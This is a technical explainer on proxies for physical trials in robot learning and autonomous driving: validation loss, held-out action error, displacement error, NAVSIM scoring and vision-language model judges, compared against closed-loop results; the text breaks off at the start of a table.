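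Even a perfect simulator might not match the result of each physical trial. If a policy has a 50% chance of success from every starting scene, a real rollout and a perfectly simulated one from the same scene will give the same result only half the time, as will two real rollouts. Simulation saves the most physical work when the starting scene largely determines the result, for example when the robot always fails to reach objects at the far edge of the table. The evaluator also needs new pairs of real and simulated rollouts for each new policy, because a correction measured on a policy that grasps firmly may be wrong for one that pushes.

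## Prediction error on recorded demonstrations in place of trials

Open-loop evaluation tests the policy only on recorded demonstrations, so it doesn't have to compute what the robot's cameras would see after each action, as a simulator does. It also gives nearly the same number every time.

### Validation loss and held-out action error

Training reduces a policy's loss, which measures how badly the policy does on the training examples. Validation loss is the same measure calculated on demonstrations kept out of training. The distinction matters because a large network can memorise its training examples. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) found that policies trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted those demonstrations almost perfectly but succeeded least often on the robot.

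Different types of policy have different losses, so an evaluator can't use validation loss to compare them. Cowling therefore also calculates held-out action error:

*action error = (1/NHJ) Σₙ Σₕ Σⱼ |âₙₕⱼ − aₙₕⱼ|*

Here *a* is the demonstrator's action, *â* is the policy's, *N* is the number of recorded frames and *J* is the number of joints. These policies predict actions in chunks, and *H* is the number of steps the robot would carry out from each chunk before the policy receives new images. *H* is 100 steps (3.3 seconds) for ACT and 24 steps (0.8 seconds) for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse further into the future, so this difference alone tends to make ACT's action error higher.

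### Why a diffusion policy's loss is not an error in its actions

ACT's loss is essentially the average difference between its actions and the demonstrator's. A diffusion policy learns differently. The training software takes a chunk of demonstrated actions *a*, mixes in random noise *ε*, and trains the network to estimate the noise:

*x = √s · a + √(1 − s) · ε*

*loss = average of (ε̂ − ε)²*

The network receives the mixture *x* along with the camera images, and *ε̂* is its estimate of the noise. The value of *s* varies from nearly 1 (almost clean actions) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). To control the robot, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it over several steps, leaving a chunk of actions. Flow matching, which π0.5 and the smaller pretrained policy SmolVLA use, is similar, but the network predicts the direction from the noisy actions to the clean ones.

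Validation loss measures how well the network repairs corrupted actions, averaged over all levels of corruption, but the robot carries out only the final result. Cowling scored 700 checkpoints (copies of a policy saved during training) and found that validation loss and the error in the final actions can move in opposite directions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while action error stayed about level with little training data and fell by up to 29% with more.

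Cowling's explanation is that these networks partly memorise the training actions and learn to pull any noisy input towards them. The correct actions for a new recording are not among the memorised ones, so many of the individual repairs pull strongly towards the wrong action. Even so, the complete sequence of repairs ends at a memorised action that suits the situation fairly well. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss would have ended every one of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

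### The robomimic result

Developers have long disagreed about whether to choose checkpoints by validation loss. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* quotes developers on both sides. ACT's developers used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, while the team behind robomimic, a set of robot-learning software and data, found that such a checkpoint could be "50 to 100% worse" than the best one.

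The robomimic paper, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), used simulation, which made it practical to test every checkpoint in 50 rollouts. On a task that involves putting a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts and the one with the lowest validation loss in 2.7%. On a task in which two arms move a hammer between bins, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. For these runs, the team set aside 30% of the demonstrations for validation instead of the usual 10%, so a shortage of validation data probably didn't cause the gap. Validation loss was typically lowest early in training, while success rates kept improving for much longer.

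The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the highest of 40 noisy success rates is partly due to luck. Luck could account for perhaps ten percentage points, but not for nearly 80.

Taking the last checkpoint was also unreliable. Across the paper's main comparisons, both rules yielded policies that were 10% to 100% worse than the best. Success could change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training.

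### Four types of policy and a green ball

Cowling tested whether held-out error works better for newer policies on a real robot. The robot, an SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One person recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling held out 25 and used the rest to make training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, each including all the smaller sets. Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 on every set, usually with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Cowling then compared the held-out error of 82 checkpoints with their results in 930 physical rollouts, which all used the same ten ball arrangements and a 30-second limit.

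Within each type of policy, checkpoints with lower action error succeeded more often, but so did checkpoints trained on more demonstrations. To separate the two effects, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on the number of demonstrations. The table compares the real rank correlations with the simulated ones. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained a version on demonstrations trimmed to remove the pause before the demonstrator started moving.

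| Policy | Error and success, all checkpoints | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

For ACT, prediction error had a correlation of −0.88 with success, but the number of demonstrations predicted success equally well. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero.

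This last result is weaker evidence against action error than it seems. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, and in the companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes in ten. ACT's seeds differed on the robot by no more than chance would produce, so there may have been no real differences for action error to predict. SmolVLA's seeds did differ, mostly in how often the arm started moving. With 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of the ten rollouts for the four seeds, although their action errors were within about 1% of each other.

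Action error was a worse predictor of success when comparing different types of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success across the table's five rows was +0.90, so the policies with the lowest error tended to succeed least often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in only three of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. Five policies in random order would reach +0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The different chunk lengths also explain part of the reversal. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both carry out 50 steps per chunk. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11 (roughly five degrees per joint), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

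### Arms that never left the rest position

The main reason was that some policies left the arm in its rest position for the entire rollout. This happened in 96% of rollouts with untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% with SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5. The demonstrator always moved eventually, so no recording shows an arm that stays still for 30 seconds.

Prediction error on the recordings even rewards a policy for staying still. The demonstrator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all recorded frames. During most of a pause, the correct prediction is no movement. When the pause ends, the next recorded images show the arm moving toward the ball, whatever the policy predicted. In a rollout, an arm that doesn't move produces almost the same images again, so the policy is likely to keep it still.

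Chunk length may explain part of the difference between policies. A pause of 2.8 seconds lasts 84 steps, so ACT's 100-step chunks usually include some movement, even when they begin with the first frame. Diffusion Policy carries out only 24 steps at a time, and for most of the pause the demonstrator did nothing in the next 24 steps. But chunk length can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA and π0.5 have equal chunk lengths and only SmolVLA froze.

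Removing the pauses from Diffusion Policy's training data raised its success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, comparing versions matched for seed and amount of data. The versions trained without pauses scored slightly worse on their own validation recordings. Those recordings also had the pauses removed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but nothing in them suggested such a large improvement.

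The physical trials also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. When Cowling retested untrimmed Diffusion Policy in brighter light, it started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. Validation recordings made under the same conditions as the training data can't reveal this kind of sensitivity to lighting either.

Among the rollouts in which SmolVLA started, action error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of these rollouts and π0.5 in 73%, which fits their nearly equal errors. Action error can therefore help predict performance on the part of the task that the demonstrations cover. However, the correlation was computed across checkpoints trained on different amounts of data, so the number of demonstrations might predict these successes just as well. Cowling recommends reporting separately how often the arm starts and how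 often it succeeds once it has started.

### How small errors grow

Even a policy that always starts the task can have a low held-out error and still fail, because one error on the robot can lead to others. Researchers call this compounding error. It doesn't show up on recordings because the policy makes each prediction from the demonstrator's position, regardless of its earlier errors.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each step adds an error of δ to the hand's position, and the policy responds to its existing error *e* by multiplying it by *g*:

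*eₜ₊₁ = g · eₜ + δ*

A policy corrects part of its earlier error if *g* is below 1 and increases it if *g* is above 1. In the table, δ is 1 mm and always in the same direction.

| Response to earlier errors | Error on recordings | Error after 20 steps on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 10% per step (*g* = 0.9) | 1 mm | 9 mm |
| Leaves them unchanged (*g* = 1) | 1 mm | 20 mm |
| Enlarges them by 10% per step (*g* = 1.1) | 1 mm | 57 mm |

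The three policies look identical on the recordings because the demonstrator was always in the right place, so *e* was always zero. One remedy is to record demonstrations in which the demonstrator starts with a mistake and then corrects it. Training on these recordings teaches the policy to recover, and the evaluator can also use them to measure whether it does.

Held-out error can also penalise good behaviour. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle 10 cm to the left in half the recordings and 10 cm to the right in the rest, a policy that picks a side at random is 20 cm off half the time and exact the rest of the time. Heading straight for the obstacle is always 10 cm off. Both policies have the same mean absolute error, but the one that hits the obstacle has half the mean squared error.

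### Sixty-seven metrics for inserting a plug

Validation loss and action error predict success poorly, but software can calculate many other measures from the same recordings, and one of them might predict it better. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tried 67 such measures. A robot with a five-fingered hand had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another, using separate policies for grasping and inserting. The team tested 281 policies from seven families in about 1,700 physical trials.

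For each policy, the software took 50 frames from each recording kept out of training and had the policy predict what to do next. The 67 metrics included validation loss, many kinds of action error, the smoothness of the predicted motion, and measures of how certain the policy was. With so many metrics, some will match the physical results by luck, so the team counted a correlation as reliable only if it passed a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, covered at least ten checkpoints, and kept its sign when any one policy was left out.

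Only five metrics passed, and only for 21 insertion checkpoints from the iDP3 family, which uses three-dimensional point clouds instead of ordinary images. Their Pearson correlations with successful insertion ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, compared with +0.08 for validation loss on the same checkpoints. No metric reliably predicted how often a policy picked up the plug, perhaps because grasps fail when the fingers first touch the plug, and recorded images don't show how it would respond to a different touch. No metric worked across groups that mixed image-based and point-cloud policies, either.

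The five metrics measure the speed, length, directness, jerk and high-frequency content of the predicted path, not prediction error. They are so strongly correlated that they amount to a single measure. Policies whose predictions jumped from frame to frame tended to hover near the socket without lining up the plug.

A correlation of −0.70 from 21 checkpoints has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.38 to −0.87. The true correlations are probably weaker than reported, because these five metrics were the best of 67. A test on new iDP3 checkpoints would show how useful the metrics are. Like other scores for smooth motion, they give good scores to staying still, so among Cowling's policies the best scores would probably have gone to those whose arms never started moving.

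### How much a proxy helps when choosing a checkpoint

Even an imperfect correlation can be useful. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and picks the one with the best proxy score. If both the proxy scores and the true success rates follow bell curves and the relationship between them is linear (in statistical terms, if they are jointly normal), then, with each measured in standard deviations from its average,

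*true performance = r · proxy score + √(1 − r²) · noise*

where *r* is the correlation, with its sign changed if necessary so that a higher proxy score is better. The highest of 20 proxy scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The noise averages zero, so the chosen checkpoint's true performance is on average 1.87*r* standard deviations above the mean.

The table applies this to checkpoints whose true success rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The last column is for a developer who uses the proxy only to shortlist five checkpoints, then identifies the best of those without error in physical trials. The figures are approximate.

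| Correlation *r* | Average gain from choosing by proxy | Average gain from shortlisting five, then testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 12 points |
| 0.3 | 6 points | 15 points |
| 0.75 | 14 points | 18 points |
| 1 | 19 points | 19 points |

If the proxy has a correlation of 0.75 with true success rates, about the level of the best plug metrics, testing five shortlisted checkpoints gains nearly as much as testing all 20 perfectly. Choosing by the proxy alone would also beat choosing by ten rollouts per checkpoint. At a success rate near 50%, ten rollouts have a standard error of 16 points, so the measured success rates would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the true ones. Choosing by them would gain about ten points and take 200 rollouts.

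This supports using a proxy to shortlist policies within a family where it has already worked. However, the gain depends on the correlation among the actual candidates, which was close to zero for Cowling's checkpoints trained on the same data. Choosing between those checkpoints by action error would be little better than choosing at random.

The formula also fails when the candidates include a group with good proxy scores and a hidden fault. Of Cowling's five sets of policies, the one with the lowest action error almost never moved. A few rollouts of each shortlisted policy would usually catch a fault this common, but they wouldn't recover better policies that the proxy had already ruled out.

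Cowling also recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, and found that ACT's error was within 2% of its final value after 20% to 40% of the training steps. But Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so it is unknown whether success levelled off at the same time. According to Cowling, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% in the earlier Hugging Face experiment while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

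### Scoring only the critical moments

Another improvement is to calculate action error only where accuracy matters. When a robot moves a bottle, its fingers must line up closely with the neck, but it can then carry the bottle high or low. The carrying takes longer and varies more between demonstrations, so it dominates the average error. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the critical parts of each recording, such as grasping, inserting and precise alignment, and calculates squared action error on those parts only. The metric also averages overlapping predictions, as the robot's software does during a rollout, and tolerates small differences in timing.

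Across 27 checkpoints tested in simulation, the metric had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The checkpoint that scored lowest on the metric was also the most successful, while the one with the lowest squared error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often. Most of the improvement in rank correlation came from selecting the critical parts, and shifting the chosen intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference.

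The largest change was among five policies trained on 20% to 100% of the data. Ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (rho = +0.90), whereas the new metric ranked them mostly correctly (rho = −0.70). In Cowling's study, ordinary action error fell steadily as data grew, so developers can't even rely on it to show that a policy has benefited from more demonstrations.

The results on real robots are less consistent. Huang and colleagues compared four policies on four tasks, such as pouring water and folding a towel, under two conditions: unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar surroundings. The new metric identified the best policy in four of the eight comparisons, and ordinary error did so in two, the number expected from random guessing. On the unplugging task in unfamiliar surroundings, both metrics ranked the policies partly in reverse. Different people had recorded the training and validation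 demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score badly just because it had learned another person's style.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric still can't measure what the robot's actions would cause, and that it may penalise a valid method that no demonstrator used. It also wouldn't reliably detect a frozen arm. Leaving out idle frames removes the reward for staying still, but the remaining frames all come from recordings in which the arm has already started moving.

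Detecting that fault without a robot requires a separate test. Cowling has proposed one but not yet tried it. It would show each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The demonstrator's actions would be the wrong standard for this test because the demonstrator was usually still waiting in those frames.

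## Scoring driving systems on recorded traffic

For years, self-driving car researchers relied on an open-loop measure much like action error, but they found it misleading and replaced it with a better one. Many driving policies output a planned path for the next few seconds, and separate software steers the car along it. The simplest test gives the policy a recorded scene and compares its path with the human driver's.

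### Displacement error

Displacement error is the average distance between the two paths:

*displacement error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖*

Here *p̂* is the planned position at moment *t*, *p* is the human driver's position, and *T* is the number of moments compared. A typical test compares the paths every half second for two seconds.

Displacement error became popular because it needs only existing recordings, which avoids the problems of testing on a real car or in a simulator. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out that testing every small improvement on a real car costs too much, and that experimental software can hurt people in real traffic. A simulator removes the danger, but a closed-loop test can take hours per policy, and the same policy's score varies from run to run.

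The metric measures only the distance from the human driver's path, so a path half a metre too far to the left gets the same score whether the space there is empty or occupied by a parked car. Like action error, it can also penalise a good alternative to what the human did. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a turn without a protected green light, where a driver might wait, creep forward or go.

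Tampuu and colleagues describe an early study by Codevilla and colleagues that compared measures computed on recorded data with closed-loop results for 45 driving models. Squared error in the predicted controls had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of successful trials. Absolute error did better, at over 0.6, but even this best measure predicted driving performance only loosely.

### Driving without looking

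Many developers compared driving systems by their displacement errors on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zhiqi Li and colleagues undermined this practice by showing that a small network could match the best nuScenes results using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. The network received no camera images, so it could not detect a pedestrian in front of the car.

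About 75% of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A network can predict without seeing the road that a car holding a steady 10 metres per second will be 20 metres further along in two seconds. *iPad* also lists closed-loop results for AD-MLP, a network that doesn't see the road, which completed none of its 220 simulated routes successfully.

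In the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a larger planning benchmark, the entry that ranked first in the open-loop test drove poorly in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality.

Displacement error also leaves out the software that turns a path into steering and braking. Guo and colleagues list two versions of a policy called TCP with the same displacement error, 1.70 metres. One follows the planned path and has a closed-loop driving score of 59.90. The other combines the path with directly predicted controls and scores 40.70.

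### NAVSIM simulates the plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, still uses recorded scenes but no longer measures the distance from the human driver's path. Its designers chose scenes in which the car's past motion is a poor guide to what it should do next. Each test has three steps:

1. The policy receives the recorded sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds.
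2. Software drives a simulated car along the path and updates its position ten times a second, while all other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording.
3. Software compares the simulated car's motion with the map and the other traffic, and calculates a score.

The policy never sees the result of its plan, so the evaluation is still open-loop. The score is

*NAVSIM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12*

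where each term ranges from 0 to 1:

- *NC* (no at-fault collision) and *DAC* (drivable-area compliance) act as gates. A plan that causes a crash or leaves the road normally scores zero, regardless of the other terms.
- *TTC* (time to collision) is for keeping enough time to avoid a crash.
- *C* (comfort) is for avoiding harsh acceleration and jerk.
- *EP* (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what was achievable.

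The benchmark averages the score over all scenes and usually reports it out of 100. A plan can get full marks even if it is several metres from the human driver's path.

The formula penalizes slow driving only lightly. A plan that is faultless but makes half the achievable progress scores (5 + 2 + 2.5)/12 = 0.79, and a car that never moves can score 7/12 = 0.58. Avoiding crashes in one more scene in every hundred raises a policy's overall score by about 0.9 points, while one more percentage point of progress adds only about 0.4.

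### Bench2Drive's driving score

The closed-loop test in Wang and colleagues' comparison is Bench2Drive, which runs in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. A policy drives 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a difficult situation such as a merge or a sudden obstacle. Other vehicles react to the policy's car. The driving score is

*driving score = average over routes of (share of route completed × product of penalties)*

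Each infraction multiplies the route's score by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A policy that finishes a route but hits one car and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 points.

Evaluators treat slow driving in two ways. CARLA's own rules multiply the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, while Bench2Drive's rules measure speed separately and set a longer time limit. The policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

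The table compares two imaginary policies to show how the choice of scoring rules changes the balance between caution and progress. The fast policy makes full progress but hits a vehicle in 10% of NAVSIM scenes or CARLA routes. The cautious policy never hits anything, but it makes only 80% of the achievable progress in NAVSIM and commits one slow-driving infraction on every CARLA route. Neither policy makes any other mistakes.

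| Scoring rule | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 90 | 92 |
| Driving score, Bench2Drive's rules | 96 | 100 |
| Driving score, CARLA's rules | 96 | 70 |

### The 2026 comparison

Wang and colleagues collected published results to see which open-loop measure agrees better with the driving score. For displacement error, they found results for seven policies and report a rank correlation of −0.36. A perfect proxy would have −1, because a lower error is better. The figures they list give about −0.14 instead. With seven policies, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

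Across the eight policies found with a NAVSIM score, that score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The last row of the table gives this correlation for each column.

| Policy | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
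| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.83 | |

The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because they cover different sets of policies and the driving scores in the displacement comparison follow CARLA's stricter rules. But UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both. The NAVSIM score ranks these three in the same order as their driving scores, while displacement error (0.73, 0.82 and 0.92 metres respectively) reverses that order.

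Progress correlated more strongly with the driving score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). Wang and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since all eight policies avoid at-fault collisions in about 98% of scenes or more. That is only part of the explanation, because NAVSIM's standard test has about 12,000 scenes, enough to show that UniAD causes roughly four times as many collisions as SafeDrive. The low correlation also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which has the best collision figure but a mediocre driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises to 0.67. With only eight policies, the difference between the correlations for progress and collision avoidance could easily be due to chance.

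### Why SafeDrive fell from third to fifth

SafeDrive, which checks its candidate plans closely for collisions and departures from the road, ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to overly cautious driving. In a four-second test, a cautious policy loses only a little progress. Over a whole route, it can miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time, or never find a gap in traffic that passes its safety checks.

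This is possible, but the figures give it little support. Wang and colleagues say that penalties for slow driving lowered SafeDrive's score, but the driving scores in this comparison follow Bench2Drive's rules, which omit those penalties. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two policies that overtook it in the ranking.

SafeDrive beats both other policies on every NAVSIM term where the policies differ, so no choice of weights, even one that favors progress, could rank it below them. The disagreement probably comes from something NAVSIM doesn't measure, such as how the policy responds to traffic that reacts to it, or how well the control software follows its plans. SafeDrive's route completion and average speed on Bench2Drive would help show whether caution was the problem.

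### How much a correlation of 0.90 is worth

A rank correlation of 0.90 from eight policies has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues note that the same policy's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run.

The choice of policies also matters. Guo and colleagues report both scores for their policy, iPad. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both for three other policies.

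| Policy | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 65.0 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 |

Adding these four to the original eight lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.57. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of the twelve but ranks eighth in driving score. iPad also fits poorly with the idea that progress predicts success, because it makes almost as much progress on NAVSIM as SparseDriveV2 (88.0 against 88.6) but scores 24 points lower on Bench2Drive.

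The lower figure, 0.57, may be too low. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude policies whose developers used different versions for the two benchmarks, for example with different cameras or a larger network, but nobody has checked the four added policies for such differences. A mismatch would weaken the correlation even if NAVSIM were a good proxy. Only new tests of identical versions on both benchmarks would show whether the true value is closer to 0.90 or to 0.57.

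Wang and colleagues cite a study by the self-driving company Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as researchers scaled up one family of models. The relationship did not hold between families. Even within a family, the study doesn't establish that open-loop error can be used to identify the better of two equally large models trained on the same data. Cowling's robot-arm experiments found no clear evidence that action error can be used this way.

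### Policies that plan turns well and drive them badly

CARLA is a simulator with game-like graphics and scripted situations, so agreement with Bench2Drive is only indirect evidence about real roads. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading policies could complete ordinary turns at junctions. They used three newer simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild real scenes from driving recordings and produce realistic images. As a check, they replayed the human drivers' recorded paths in the same simulators.

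| | Score on NAVSIM's second version | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Between 86% and 95% of these policies' plans succeeded on NAVSIM's own turning scenes, even though Gao and colleagues applied a stricter rule there than in the simulators. Most of the closed-loop failures had little to do with traffic. The cars typically left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or didn't take the turn.

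NAVSIM doesn't measure how driving errors compound, because every scene starts from a position that the human driver reached. Gao and colleagues measured this compounding in a driving system called garage. When they placed the car at the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove by itself, this happened in 12% of frames. NAVSIM's second version requires another plan four seconds later, but the images for that plan still come from near the human driver's path.

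They also tested how large an error it takes to make a turn fail. They chose 44 turns that WA-JEPA had passed from eight slightly different starting points, then rotated the car by 4° towards the outside of the bend as it entered the junction. WA-JEPA failed 14 of them. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused no failures. In the opposite experiment, they took ten turns that garage had failed and rotated each of its plans to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than a degree. It then completed seven of the turns. When they rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions, it completed none.

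The three simulators also disagree with each other. WA-JEPA passes the fewest turns of the four policies on AlpaSim and the most on HUGSIM. For these policies, NAVSIM has a rank correlation of 0.8 with HUGSIM and −1 with AlpaSim. Four policies are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they show how much a proxy's apparent quality can depend on the simulator it is checked against. Part of the disagreement may come from the developers' choices, since policies tended to do best on the simulator that their developers had trained on or reported results for.

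### Harder recordings

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) defend open-loop tests, including displacement error, as long as the scenes are difficult and varied. They recreated 15 Beijing junctions in CARLA from roadside camera footage, with 800 traffic scenarios that include U-turns, yellow lights and pedestrians. They trained five policies on some of these scenarios and tested them on others, both open-loop and closed-loop.

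| Policy | Displacement error | Closed-loop success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

AD-MLP, which had done well on nuScenes without camera images, came last on both measures. Displacement error also correctly ranked TCP below the three better policies. But among those three, the policy with the highest error succeeded most often.

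AD-MLP's result is also suspiciously bad. Its average error after one second was 4.98 metres. Even a car braking at its limit of about 8 metres per second squared ends up only 4 metres short of where its initial speed would have taken it in that time. A network that predicted constant speed should therefore have done better, so part of the error may come from how the network was trained or set up. The closed-loop test is also easier than real traffic in one respect, because the other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car.

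NAVSIM's own results provide better support for testing on harder scenes. Yang and colleagues warn that scores on the standard test are now so close that small differences are hard to interpret. On NAVSIM's second version, the policies EponaV2 and SpanVLA score 88.9 and 86.4. On navhard, a more difficult set of scenes, they score 52.0 and 40.1, so the gap grows from 2.5 points to nearly 12. Closed-loop tests are still needed to check whether the policy that leads on navhard also drives better.

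## Vision-language models as judges of success

NAVSIM's software can score a driving plan because it has the position of every car. A physical robot trial usually leaves only camera recordings, which a person typically watches to decide whether the robot did the task. Evaluators can instead have a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, judge the recordings. This saves people from watching every rollout, though the robot still has to carry out each one.

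### From a video to a verdict

*OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a video model for simulating robots, describes a typical procedure. Software sends GPT-5 the task instruction and 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, in order. GPT-5 is prompted to return a 1 if the robot fully completed the task and a 0 otherwise, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

A judge can also estimate progress throughout the rollout. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025), a simulated benchmark unrelated to RoboArena, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate how much of the task was complete at each frame, then averaged the estimates over the last 30% of frames. The prompt also included the simulator's record of object positions and contacts, which isn't available in a physical trial.

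Vision-language models can judge rollouts quickly and cheaply. The judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes 0.26 seconds per rollout on one H100 chip, which costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video preparation and running the service. A person would need over eight hours to watch 1,000 rollouts of 30 seconds each.

### What the camera misses

A judge that relies on images can miss failures that the camera doesn't show. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated arm place a small cube in a tray. In some failures, the arm lowered the cube but never let go, so the cube hung above the tray floor. If the bottom of the cube was below the rim, the rim could hide the gap from a low front camera. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 148 of 160 such failures as successes. It accepted none of the 160 failures in which the cube hung above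 the rim.

Judges also have trouble seeing contact. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus et al., 2026) tested them on simulated rollouts in which a robot had to pick one object out of a cluttered scene. When the gripper had touched nothing, Gemini 3.1 answered more than half the time that the gripper had touched an object and tried to grasp it.

### FailBench

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with physical robots and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the others were staged or created by altering successful attempts. They kept the success or failure labels that came with the recordings, but inspected roughly a quarter of the attempts and replaced any attempt whose label was wrong or ambiguous. Some of the attempts they didn't inspect probably still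 have wrong labels, so a judge that made no mistakes might not get a perfect score.

The main measure is balanced accuracy:

*balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2*

Navasardyan and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy separately for each of the 13 sources that contain both successful and failed attempts, then averaged the results. A judge that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, scores about 0.50 on this metric regardless of how many attempts succeeded.

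Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, though its score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source. On assembly tasks, where success depends on precise contact between small parts, no model exceeded 0.60. The 13 judges did not include the strongest general-purpose models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so newer judges may do better.

Five of the judges were specialists that their developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested each specialist's base model with the same prompt and settings.

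| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Base model's balanced accuracy |
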